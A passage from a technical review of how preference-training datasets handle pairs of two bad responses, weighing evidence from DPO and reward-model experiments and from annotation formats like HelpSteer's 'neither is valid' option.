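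Models of the "neither" answer are more relevant to both-bad pairs. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Chatbot Arena votes to predict how well each of 130 language models would do on a given prompt. To handle votes of "both are bad", they added a fictitious bad model with a score of 0, which gives the same formula as the third alternative with *t* at 0. They combined this with Rao and Kupper's treatment of ties. If equal responses tie half the time in Rao and Kupper's original model, the combined version predicts that two language models scoring 2 will tie in 45% of votes and both be rejected in 6%. For two scoring −2, it predicts ties in 4% and rejections in 79%. The combined version can therefore distinguish equally good from equally bad, but it scores language models on a prompt, not individual responses.

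Rho and Lee applied the third-alternative model to individual responses. They had a small language model (270 million parameters) continue the openings of film reviews, and they defined the true quality of a continuation as how positive it was, as measured by a program. A simulated annotator chose one of two continuations or "neither". The reward model trained on these choices was meant to score acceptable continuations above 0.

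One test used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring continuation for each of 1,000 prompts. With one candidate per prompt, the model wrongly accepted a bad continuation in 104 cases. With 32 candidates, it did so in 210, because more candidates gave it more chances to overrate a bad one. Generating the candidates in two batches of 16 and requiring a higher score to accept one reduced the number to 63.

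These results show that a reward model can learn something about the level of quality from "neither" answers when the third-alternative model's assumptions hold. They can't show whether those assumptions hold for people, because the simulated annotator had a fixed threshold and satisfied IIA by design. The fall from 210 to 63 also came from requiring a higher score, so it doesn't measure how much better the reward model was than one trained without "neither".

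Rho and Lee also warn against removing "neither" answers to balance a dataset. Under their model, deleting half of them at random would raise every score by ln 2, or about 0.7, and so make some unacceptable responses look acceptable. Deleting all of them leaves ordinary comparisons, which have no zero point. They note that HelpSteer2-Preference did this, using "neither response is valid" only to decide which pairs to discard.

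## What training on such pairs does to a model

If the labels on both-bad pairs are mostly arbitrary, a model should do better when trained without those pairs. Yeh and colleagues tried something close to this in 2024. After relabelling a sample of Anthropic-HH, they cleaned the whole dataset with a method they call Source-Aware Cleaning and released the result as HH-Clean.

Nobody could reread every pair, so the method goes by the votes of the eight reward models. It makes two changes:

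1. Where all eight reward models oppose the original label (about 7% of the dataset), it flips the label.
2. Where five to seven of them oppose the label *and* the pair comes from the harmless split, it removes the pair. These pairs make up 31% of the harmless split, or about 8% of the dataset.

The flips are meant to correct clear mistakes, and the removals are a rough way to take out both-bad pairs, which the researchers say were most common in that part of their sample.

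The researchers then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on each version of the data. Both models answered 100 prompts from the Anthropic-HH test set, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10. The model trained on HH-Clean won or tied on 77% of the prompts, a higher rate than any of the ten other cleaning methods they tried produced. With three other preference training methods, the figure was between 71% and 73%. The model trained on HH-Clean also ranked the two responses in a test pair in the same order as the label for 83% of pairs, compared with 72% for the other model. Yeh and colleagues conclude that excluding both-bad pairs improves alignment.

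### What the removals contributed

HH-Clean is probably the better dataset, but neither figure shows that removing both-bad pairs is the reason, because the method changes two things at once.

The 77% also counts ties as successes, so two equally good models could produce it with 23 wins, 54 ties and 23 losses. With only 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points.

The accuracy figures are hard to compare because each model was tested on a different test set. Suppose an original test set has 100 pairs, of which the cleaning would flip 7 and remove 8, and a model matches 72 of the labels. These might include only 2 of the 7 and 3 of the 8, since the reward models mostly disagree with those labels and the model may too. After the cleaning, the same model matches 5 of the 7 flipped labels and 67 of the 85 untouched ones, so its accuracy rises from 72% to 78% (72 of 92). This effect could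 account for more than half of the 11-point gain.

In a third, more useful measurement, Yeh and colleagues had a ninth reward model score each model's answers to the full test set. They did the same for several simpler cleaning methods.

| Change to the training data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.30 |
| Remove pairs whose label all eight reward models oppose | 5.49 |
| Flip those pairs | 6.00 |
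| Flip those pairs and remove low-agreement pairs from the harmless split (Source-Aware Cleaning) | 7.32 |
| Remove every pair whose label at least five reward models oppose | 7.14 |
| Flip every such pair | 7.40 |
| Remove every pair whose label one particular reward model opposes | 7.22 |

Flipping alone raised the average reward by 0.70, and adding the removals raised it by another 1.32, about two thirds of the total gain. This is the paper's best evidence that the removals helped.

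It is less clear that the removals helped because both responses were bad. Flipping every low-agreement pair in both splits kept all the both-bad pairs in the data and still did slightly better than Source-Aware Cleaning. Flipping an arbitrary label should gain nothing, because the reverse label is just as arbitrary. The flips may instead have helped by correcting wrong labels, and some of the removals may have helped by discarding others. This comparison is also confounded, because the flips changed pairs in the helpful split that Source-Aware Cleaning leaves alone.

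The removals also reduced the harmless split from about 27% of the pairs to 20%, so the model trained on a larger share of helpfulness pairs. That alone could raise its scores. None of the ten comparison methods controls for this by removing the same number of harmless pairs at random. The ninth reward model probably also shares many preferences with the eight that guided the cleaning, which favors any method that follows their votes.

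Low agreement among reward models is a rough proxy for a both-bad pair. The pair about the smallest breed of dog has low agreement but comes from the *helpful* split, so Source-Aware Cleaning keeps it, and the model still learns to prefer "I don't really know". The method also keeps pairs from the *harmless* split on which four or more reward models agreed with the label, though human annotators often rejected both responses in those pairs too. A direct test would require removing pairs that people had judged both-bad.

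### Pairs with equal scores

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared training on equally bad pairs with training on equally good ones. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rates the responses, and selected 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high score and 2,000 in which both had the same low score. They then trained two models on each set with DPO.

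The results come from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo. Judges tend to favor long answers, so the benchmark also gives a win rate that corrects for length.

| Training pairs | LLaMA-3-8B, corrected | LLaMA-3-8B, raw | Mistral-7B, corrected | Mistral-7B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.73% | 10.19% | 2.39% | 1.24% |
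| Equal high scores | 2.68% | 6.34% | 4.20% | 2.42% |
| Equal low scores | 2.88% | 7.58% | 3.27% | 1.93% |

The low-scoring pairs did slightly better on LLaMA and slightly worse on Mistral. Pang and colleagues interpret this as a slight positive effect of quality, but only the Mistral result fits that interpretation. They give no standard errors for these runs, but the starting models had standard errors of about 1 point on LLaMA and 0.4 on Mistral, so most of the differences between high and low pairs could be due to chance. The experiment provides no good evidence that training on pairs of equally bad responses is worse for a model than training on pairs of equally good ones.

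Compared with the starting models, LLaMA's raw win rate fell by about 3 to 4 points after training on either set, while Mistral's improved slightly. Pairs of equal quality can therefore do some harm, at least to one model, but the harm to LLaMA did not depend on the responses being bad.

Pang and colleagues also trained LLaMA on three sets of 5,000 pairs with large, medium and small differences in score. The win rate fell as the difference shrank. This supports the view that the difference between two responses' scores matters more than how high the scores are.

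None of this settles how human labels on two wrong answers affect a model. A low score in UltraFeedback doesn't mean that a person would find the response unacceptable, and the paper doesn't explain how one of two equally scored responses was chosen. If the choice was random, the labels contained no shared preference for a model to learn. Human annotators who consistently pick the longer or more confident of two bad answers could do damage that this experiment wouldn't detect. The training was also brief. At the batch size the researchers used elsewhere, 2,000 pairs give only about 16 model updates.

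### Learning from a difference between weak responses

Geng and colleagues make the strongest case that the absolute quality of the responses hardly matters. Their delta learning hypothesis says that a model can improve by training on pairs whose chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, as long as the rejected response is worse. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses.

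In the experiment with section headings, DPO made the model write far more headings than either response in a pair had. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to copy the responses with three headings, instead lowered the number of headings per response from 5.9 to 4.4.

The same contrast appeared with real responses. The researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained two Llama models on the rest. The table shows the models' average scores on eight benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and truthfulness.

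| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitation of the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

To check whether the direction of the difference mattered, the researchers trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, it fell to 63.2. Both changes are small but in the expected direction.

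The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each of 271,000 prompts, the chosen response came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. The researchers assumed that the larger model's response was better and had nobody judge the pairs. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with responses from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model supplied the chosen responses and a 0.5-billion-parameter model the rejected ones, the average still rose to 59.3, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model itself scored only 45.8.

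Geng and colleagues also prove a simple version of their hypothesis. A student model answers yes-or-no questions and learns from two teachers, one of them right more often than the other. Let *x* be the question, written as a list of numbers, and let *c* and *r* be the answers of the stronger and the weaker teacher, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each question moves the student's parameters in proportion to

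(*c* − *r*) *x*

If the teachers agree, the student learns nothing. If they disagree, the student moves towards the stronger teacher's answer. Suppose the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Only the stronger teacher is right on 28% of questions, and only the weaker one on 18%. More updates therefore move the student towards the truth than away from it, even if the student is already right 80% of the time. The teachers' errors can still make the student worse, but with enough parameters they rarely align with the student's own errors. With more than 2,000 parameters, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve this student.

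However, two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer, so in this proof the update is zero when both teachers are wrong. All the learning comes from questions that exactly one teacher got right. The theorem therefore shows that a student can learn from weak teachers, but it does not show that a student can learn from pairs of wrong answers.

The main experiment has a similar limitation. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered 77.7% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so most of the chosen responses to questions of that kind were presumably right. Yao and colleagues' experiment is a closer test because it used pairs of wrong answers, but language models supplied most of the labels. Neither experiment shows whether people can pick the better of two wrong answers often enough to be useful.

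### When the quality of the chosen response decides

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from the same Tülu model but seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt from best to worst, then ran DPO on different combinations. Before this training, the model had a length-corrected win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

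With UltraFeedback prompts and the best of five responses as the chosen one, the win rate after training was between 33.6% and 36.5%, whichever of the other four was the rejected one. When the worst response was always the rejected one, the win rate rose steadily with the quality of the chosen one, from 25.8% for the second-worst response to 36.5% for the best.

The second result alone doesn't show whether the effect comes from the quality of the chosen response or from the gap between it and the worst response, because a better chosen response also widens that gap. The researchers therefore built six datasets that varied the two separately. The table lists them by the average reward score of the chosen responses.

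| Average score of chosen responses | Average reward gap | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The win rate depended more on the quality of the chosen responses than on the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same raised the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the chosen responses and keeping the gap similar raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

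This careful experiment is strong evidence that developers should get better chosen responses if they can. It is weaker evidence about responses that nobody should accept, because a reward score has no fixed zero, so a score of −6.59 doesn't mean that a response is unacceptable. The reward model also ranked the responses, so the experiment contains no human labels.

Pan and colleagues explain their result with a formula for what DPO would produce in the ideal case. Let *w* be how often a response appears among the chosen ones, *l* how often it appears among the rejected ones, and *p*₀ how likely the frozen copy of the model is to write it. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the likelihood of the response after training is proportional to

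*p*₀ × (*w* / *l*)^(1/β)

where β controls how close the model stays to the copy. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the frozen copy itself, *l* equals *p*₀ and the result is just *w*. The trained model then writes exactly like the chosen responses, bad ones included. The researchers argue from this that one shouldn't expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses.

But they also note that developers usually set β between 0.03 and 0.1, which greatly increases the effect the formula predicts. If a kind of response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, training with β at 1 doubles its likelihood relative to a response that is equally common in both. With β at 0.1, training multiplies that relative likelihood by 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. Real training stops well short of this, but the formula shows how a model can overshoot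 its examples, as Geng and colleagues' model did with its 81 headings.

If annotators choose at random between two bad responses, long answers are as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and the ideal model is unchanged. But if annotators lean towards long answers, so that long answers are 1.5 times as common among the chosen as among the rejected, a β of 0.1 multiplies the likelihood of long answers by about 58. Training could therefore greatly amplify a mild preference among annotators.

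Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO can't raise the likelihood of a good response that never appears in the data. This result can hold only if training adjusts each response separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so training on one changes the likelihood of many others. For example, the model that wrote 81 headings was trained on data in which no chosen response had more than three.

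### How both findings can be true

Geng and colleagues ask whether weak pairs can improve a model at all, while Pan and colleagues ask which pairs improve it most. Training on even the worst of Pan and colleagues' six datasets raised the win rate from 12.7% to 21.3%, which supports the claim that a model can learn from weak chosen responses.

Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters up to a point. They trained the Tülu model on pairs from 21 combinations of Qwen models. Chosen responses from a model much weaker than Tülu gave smaller gains, and once the chosen responses reached Tülu's level, better ones added little. Pan and colleagues found that gains continued further as the chosen responses improved, but mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole answers. Moving from the second-worst to the best chosen response added 10.7 points there and only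 1.1 on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, so their figures would partly hide a gain concentrated on one benchmark.

The papers also tested different-sized gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pan and colleagues' smallest average gap was 1.34. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 79% of people would pick the chosen response at that gap. Most of their pairs thus had a real difference, and their experiments may have been in the range where a larger gap hardly helps. They also say that DPO learns little when the chosen and rejected responses are nearly the same.

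*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that a good chosen response is not enough if the rejected one is nearly as good. The researchers had 30 language models answer each prompt, tested several methods of selecting two answers to compare, and had another language model judge each pair. They then used DPO to train the same Tülu model on each method's pairs. Two methods that tended to pick two strong answers raised the model's average over four benchmarks by only 1.6 and 2.3 points, compared with 4.6 points for randomly picked pairs. Two methods designed to find large differences between answers raised it by 12.0 and 12.7 points, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs raised it more than 60,000 random ones did.

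The experiments suggest that a model needs a real difference in quality between the two responses to learn from a pair, and that when there is one, better chosen responses usually give better results. A correctly labeled pair of bad responses can therefore help if one is worse than the other, though less than a good pair would. A pair of equally bad responses can't help, because its label doesn't reflect any difference in quality.

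With human labels, it is hard to know which of these cases a both-bad pair falls into, because the annotator has to notice that one response is better. If labels are right 55% of the time, the average for Yao and colleagues' language models, 45 wrong labels in every 100 cancel 45 right ones, leaving a net 10 correct labels. In Geng and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o agreed with about 80% of the labels, which leaves about 60. Pairs of wrong answers might therefore carry about a sixth as much signal, even before allowing for a smaller difference between the responses. If the mistakes share a cause, such as a preference for confident answers, the model also learns that preference, which could easily outweigh the remaining signal.

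### Methods that imitate the chosen response

The effect of a bad chosen response also depends on the training method. Plain DPO can widen the gap in likelihood between two responses by making both less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues saw this when they trained Tülu on pairs with one response from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the other from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both responses were much stronger than Tülu's own, but training made both less likely, and Tülu got worse.

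Likelihood displacement is a fault when the chosen response is good, but it may be the best available outcome when both responses are bad, since the model should write neither. Even then it may not help, because the model may write something just as bad instead.

Some methods prevent displacement by adding an imitation term to DPO. The simplest version, which Pang and colleagues call DPO+NLL, rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely in absolute terms. Another, DPOP, adds a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was for the frozen copy. Both make sense if the chosen response is worth writing, but on a both-bad pair, DPO+NLL trains the model to write a bad response, and DPOP penalizes it for becoming less likely to write one.

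Pang and colleagues tested both methods on UltraFeedback with LLaMA-3-8B. The length-corrected win rates were 4.3% and 4.5%, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO. Training only to imitate the chosen responses gave 0.3%, below the starting model's 3.7%, though it slightly helped Mistral-7B. These results should make developers cautious about imitation terms, but they don't isolate the effect of bad responses, because every method used the same chosen responses.

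Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to pairs with a clear difference in score, then trains the model to imitate the chosen response in the 7,387 pairs with the smallest difference. This raised LLaMA's length-corrected win rate to 14.4%, but the model did worse on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, than it did with plain DPO. When the researchers extended the imitation step to about half the dataset, the win rate fell to 3.8%, roughly where it had started.

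MixDPO may work well when close pairs mostly contain decent responses, but it could be the wrong method for human-labeled pairs of wrong answers. Pairs of equally bad responses also have small differences, so a rule based only on the difference would send them to the imitation step. The method would need a separate check that the chosen response is acceptable.

DPO can come close to imitation when developers keep the chosen responses fixed and keep sampling the rejected ones from the model being trained. Pan and colleagues show that, for small β, this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a penalty for drifting from the frozen reference model. In their experiment with UltraFeedback, this method had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The chosen responses were the best available, so imitating them helped. If the chosen responses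 failed to answer the prompt, the model would learn to fail in the same way.

A separate reward model avoids this danger because it only scores responses and never imitates them. It also seems to benefit from different data. Melikidze and colleagues found that always preferring a large Qwen model's answer over a very small one's was the best of their methods for DPO, but by far the worst for training a reward model. Random pairs worked much better for the reward model, which the researchers attribute to the pairs' greater variety. Some pairs of bad responses might be useful for training a reward model if the labels are correct, because the language model will sometimes write bad responses that the reward model has to rank. Melikidze and colleagues used a language model as the judge throughout, so their results don't show how human mistakes on such pairs would affect the scores.

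For the joke about Six and Seven, the training method could matter more than which response is labeled better. Plain DPO would teach a model to favor the story about the Eight Immortals over the question about homophones, but it might make both responses less likely. A method with an imitation term would teach the model to tell the story.

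## Letting annotators reject both responses

If the annotator could have rejected both replies to the joke, training would have had no label favoring either. Several datasets now let annotators reject both responses. They differ in how bad the responses must be before an annotator should do so, and in what the developers then do with the pair.

### What each format records

Developers have never agreed on a standard set of answer options for annotators. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good or decline to compare them. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports that labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, also scored overall quality from 1 to 7.

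The table shows what an annotator could record about three pairs under six formats, assuming she can tell which of the two wrong routes is closer to the shortest one.

| Format | Two sensible lists of side dishes | The two replies to the joke | Two wrong routes, one nearer the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A winner | A winner | The better one |
| Forced choice, or a tie | Tie | Tie | The better one |
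| Forced choice, or "neither is valid" | A winner | Both rejected | Both rejected |
| Separate answers for a tie and "both fail" | Tie | Both rejected | Both rejected |
| A score from 1 to 5 for each response | Two high scores | Two low scores | Two low scores, perhaps different |
| A comparison, plus "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for each response | A winner, both acceptable | A winner, both unacceptable | The better one, both unacceptable |

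The third and fourth formats identify pairs in which both responses are bad, but they don't record which response is worse when the two are unequally bad, and that information can be useful for training. The last format records both. The choice between the replies to the joke would still be arbitrary, but developers would know they could ignore it.

A separate "cannot judge" option helps distinguish annotators who think both responses are bad from those who don't know enough to judge, such as someone who can't read code but has to compare two programs.

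### The rule in the HelpSteer datasets

Nvidia has released two datasets whose annotators could reject both responses, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and the later *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Both gave annotators the same seven answers, including "neither response is valid". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out ties to stop annotators from staying neutral and to make them look closely at small differences.

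The guidelines told annotators to answer "neither" only for "egregious issues", where neither response followed the instructions or gave a correct answer. Their example is a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. The second response is two hours closer, but a user who relied on either to make a call would phone Singapore while most people there are asleep.

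Many both-bad pairs don't meet this standard. Under the guidelines, annotators still give an ordinary preference when the better response breaks some of the instructions or is misleading and the worse one ignores the instructions altogether. The guidelines also rank following instructions above correctness, so an annotator with the letter to be translated into French should pick the French version with the wrong date over the accurate English summary. The user still can't send either, and the pair stays in the dataset, but the label is less arbitrary because two annotators who follow this ranking will pick the same response.

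In the second dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Annotators could answer "neither" only if both responses scored 1 or 2 for helpfulness. A response that scores 2 mostly misses what the user wanted but is "still usable and helpful in a small way", so annotators could reject responses that were of some use. The cut-off can also produce odd results. Annotators took 2 points off an English reply to a Chinese prompt, on the assumption that the user also reads English, and 4 points off a Japanese reply. Two English replies with no other fault would therefore score 3 and be ranked, while two such Japanese replies would score 1 and could be rejected.

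Annotators could also flag a prompt and skip the rating. The flags covered requests for unsafe content, medical, legal or financial advice, and anything beyond the models' abilities, such as reading a web page. This keeps most pairs like the one about the robbery out of the dataset. It probably also keeps out the question about the price of a flight, so a model can't learn from the dataset that admitting it doesn't know the fare is better than inventing one.

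### Breaking ties by length

Without a tie option, annotators need some way to choose between two equally good responses. The guidelines for both datasets tell them to slightly prefer the shorter one. This is a sensible way to counter the common preference for long answers, but it means that length determines the label for these pairs, which also inflates agreement between annotators.

The rule complicates one of the arguments for leaving out ties. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their view that comparisons pick up finer differences than scores do, but some of those preferences may be for the shorter response. Some annotators wrote in their justifications that the two responses were equal, although the form didn't offer that answer.

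### One vote out of three to five

In HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people judged each pair, and a single "neither" vote removed the pair regardless of the other votes. Wang and colleagues say they took this rule from HelpSteer2-Preference, but the earlier paper's wording suggests that its developers excluded only the "neither" vote and kept the pair if enough other votes remained.

In the earlier dataset, fewer than 10% of pairs had under three usable votes, with skipped tasks and "neither" votes both counted as unusable. The researchers filtered out another 10% of tasks for strong disagreement, which left 9,125 pairs, so there were about 10,100 before that step. The original collection had roughly 10,000 prompts, with one pair each. "Neither" votes therefore probably removed no more than a few percent of pairs, whereas 17% of votes on Chatbot Arena rejected both responses. The narrow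 definition and the flags would explain much of the difference.

The one-vote rule can remove far more than that if annotators often reject both responses. The table gives the share of pairs each rule would remove if annotators decided independently.

| Chance that an annotator answers "neither" | One vote of three | One vote of five | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 1% |
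| 10% | 27% | 41% | 3% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 10% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 50% |

Adding annotators makes the one-vote rule stricter, which is the opposite of what one usually wants from more opinions. A single demanding annotator could remove the pair about meeting people in a new city. That may be right for a developer who has plenty of data and wants only clear cases.

### Whether the option makes feedback more reliable

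The kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference can't be used to answer this question, because the researchers calculated it after removing the rejected pairs and the outlying votes. In the earlier dataset, the same filtering of outlying votes and disputed pairs raised kappa from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.843, and dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

Suppose five annotators rate a pair −3, −2, 1, 1 and 2, where negative numbers favor the first response. The filter keeps the three most similar votes, 1, 1 and 2, and drops the two from annotators who clearly preferred the first response. The pair then enters the dataset as a slight preference for the second response with almost perfect agreement.

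Even without outlier filtering, kappa is a poor measure of the effect of a reject-both option. Suppose two annotators judge many pairs, a quarter of which contain two equally bad responses. Under forced choice, they each choose at random on that quarter and agree on 85% of the rest. They pick A and B equally often.

| How the annotators answer | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Forced choice on every pair | 0.53 |
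| Both reject exactly the equally bad quarter, and "neither" counts as an answer | 0.83 |
| One rejects the worst 40% of pairs, the other the worst 10%, and "neither" counts as an answer | 0.43 |
| Either of the last two, after discarding every pair with a "neither" vote | 0.70 |

The annotators rank acceptable responses equally well in every row. Letting them reject both responses raises kappa if they share a threshold for acceptability and lowers it if they don't. Kappa is 0.70 in both cases if the rejected pairs are discarded, so that figure doesn't show whether they share a threshold.

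In this example, discarding pairs improves the dataset because it removes labels that were random guesses, but it doesn't make the remaining judgments more accurate. Being able to reject both responses might lead annotators to judge more or less carefully, but agreement on the filtered data can't show whether it does.

A direct trial would give the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups of annotators, only one of which had the option to reject both responses. For the pairs that both groups ranked, it would then check each group's labels against an answer key or against the same annotators' answers a week later. The Nvidia datasets don't allow this comparison because every annotator had the option.

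### Comparing responses and scoring them

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested a different change of format, from comparisons to separate scores. They took 720 pairs from Anthropic-HH, half from each split, and recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. In one task, the annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they picked A, B or "none" and said how large the difference was. Each annotator did both tasks on the same pairs at different times, and two annotators judged each pair.

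Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. These figures come from different scales, so a fairer test derives a preference from each annotator's two scores. Two annotators then had the same preference for 54% of pairs, compared with 59% when they compared the responses directly. The kappas were 0.38 and 0.40, respectively. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that they have no evidence that comparing is easier or less ambiguous than scoring. Their instructions were deliberately vague, and more detailed ones might have helped one format more than the other. Still, this is better evidence about written responses than Christiano and colleagues' experience with robots and Atari games.

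Filtering had much the same effect here as in the Nvidia data. Removing the roughly 13% of pairs on which the annotators disagreed most raised the kappa for comparisons from 0.43 to 0.72.

The annotators answered "none" in 20% of their comparisons, but this included ties between two good responses as well as two bad ones. The same people had scored every response, so someone could roughly separate the two kinds of tie by checking whether both scores were high or both were low. The separation would only be rough because an annotator's scores implied the same preference as their direct comparison only 60% of the time. The pairs that caused sharp disagreement in scoring were also mostly different from those that caused it in direct comparison, so how hard a pair is to judge seems to depend a good deal on which task annotators are given.

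Separate scores also let developers train a reward model with a fixed scale. Wang and colleagues had annotators both score and compare the responses in HelpSteer2, then trained two versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The first learned to predict the helpfulness scores by minimizing the squared error. This model can give both replies to the joke a low score, and each score can be interpreted without comparing it to the other. The second learned from the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula.

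On RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two responses, the first version scored 93.0% and the second 91.5%. A version that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7%, and one that learned first from scores and then from weighted comparisons scored 93.7%. These differences are small, and the Nvidia team later stopped using RewardBench, partly because superficial features of its responses could reveal the correct choice. But the results suggest that developers can learn how good a response is without ranking responses less accurately.

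### Whether annotators would use it to save effort

The Nvidia team feared that a tie option would make annotators lazy, and an option to reject both responses raises the same worry. Survey researchers use the term "satisficing" for giving whatever answer is good enough to get past a question. An annotator who faces two long, mediocre responses could press "neither" instead of working out which is better.

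Ghafouri and colleagues, citing work by the survey researcher Krosnick, say that answers shift dramatically when a survey adds "I don't know" options. The shift alone doesn't show whether people chose the option to avoid thinking or because they had no opinion and would otherwise have made one up.

Annotators have more reason to reject both responses when doing so saves them more work. On Chatbot Arena every vote takes one click, so rejecting both saves only the effort of deciding between them. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, an annotator who answers "neither" must still rate both responses on five scales, write 50 to 250 words about the helpfulness of each, and explain the final answer. Flagging a prompt saves much more work, because a flagged prompt needs no rating. It makes sense for a manager worried about low effort to check the flags first.

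An annotator can be lazy under forced choice too, pressing the same button every time and producing answers that look like ordinary preferences. A reject-both option may make carelessness easier to catch, because developers can include some pairs in which one response is known to be good. An annotator who keeps rejecting both responses in those pairs is either not reading them or being far stricter than the project intends.

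### Whose threshold counts

Annotators with different thresholds will reject different pairs, even if they work from the same definition. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) give an example in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. They trained Arabic–English models to follow principles drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Three senior scholars who had helped write those principles then compared the models' responses to 150 new prompts. The scholars could choose "Tie" if the two responses were of comparably high quality, or "Both Fail" if neither was adequate or both contained serious errors.

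In a comparison between an ordinary model and one trained on some of the new data, one of three scholars answered "Both Fail" for 32.0% of prompts, while the other two did so for 6.0% and 5.3%. Across all comparisons, Fleiss's kappa for the four possible answers was only 0.142.

If these were training pairs, removing every pair that any one scholar rejected would eliminate between 32% and 43% of them, depending on how much the scholars' rejections overlapped. Removing only those rejected by a majority would eliminate at most 11%. Under the first rule, the strictest scholar would largely decide what stayed in the dataset.

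All three scholars agreed on which model was better. The strict scholar preferred the newly trained model for 35.3% of prompts and the ordinary model for 7.3%, and the other two also favored the newly trained model by a wide margin. Their thresholds affected how many winners they named much more than which model they favored.

Individual thresholds were not entirely stable either. In a second comparison, between the ordinary model and a different trained model, one of the two lenient scholars answered "Both Fail" for 21 of 148 prompts, implying that the ordinary model's response was inadequate each time. In the first comparison, the same scholar had answered "Both Fail" for only one of those 21 prompts, preferred the trained model for six, and called a tie or preferred the ordinary model for the remaining 14. Those 14 judgments are hard to reconcile with the "Both Fail" answers if the ordinary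 model's responses were the same in both comparisons, which seems likely.

A longer definition of "bad" would probably help, but these scholars already had one and knew the subject as well as anybody. Measuring the differences between annotators may be more practical. If every annotator judges a common set of pairs, developers can see who is strict and allow for it. They can also ask which response is better before asking whether either is acceptable, so a strict annotator's rankings aren't lost.

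### Which prompts disappear

Discarding both-bad pairs disproportionately removes the prompts on which the models are weakest. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with each response failing 10% of the time, and half are hard, with each response failing 60% of the time. If the failures are independent, both responses fail on 1% of the easy prompts and 36% of the hard ones. After discarding those pairs, hard prompts make up 39% of the dataset instead of half. If two responses to the same prompt always fail together, the share of hard prompts falls to 31%.

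When two responses are equally bad, discarding the label loses little, but the prompt is worth keeping because a model that handles it badly needs training on it.

When annotators reject both responses, the cheapest way to keep the prompt is to generate more responses. If a model answers a prompt well 5% of the time, two independent attempts include a good answer in about 10% of cases, and 16 attempts do so in 56%. Annotators can't read 16 responses to every prompt, so a reward model would have to select which ones to show them, and it might leave out the good one. Taking the two responses from different models also helps, because they are less likely to fail for the same reason. HelpSteer3-Preference does this for each prompt, using 17 models in total.

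### Having an expert write the better response

Sencar and colleagues built their training data from prompts that drew bad responses, instead of discarding such prompts. Seven experts tried prompts on three language models at a time and marked each response great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a prompt only if at least one response was unacceptable.

An expert then supplied a good response by writing it from scratch, editing a model's attempt or adapting outside sources. The researchers paired it with each response that the experts had rejected, so two bad responses produced two pairs, each with an acceptable winner. If one model had answered acceptably and another hadn't, their responses could also form a pair.

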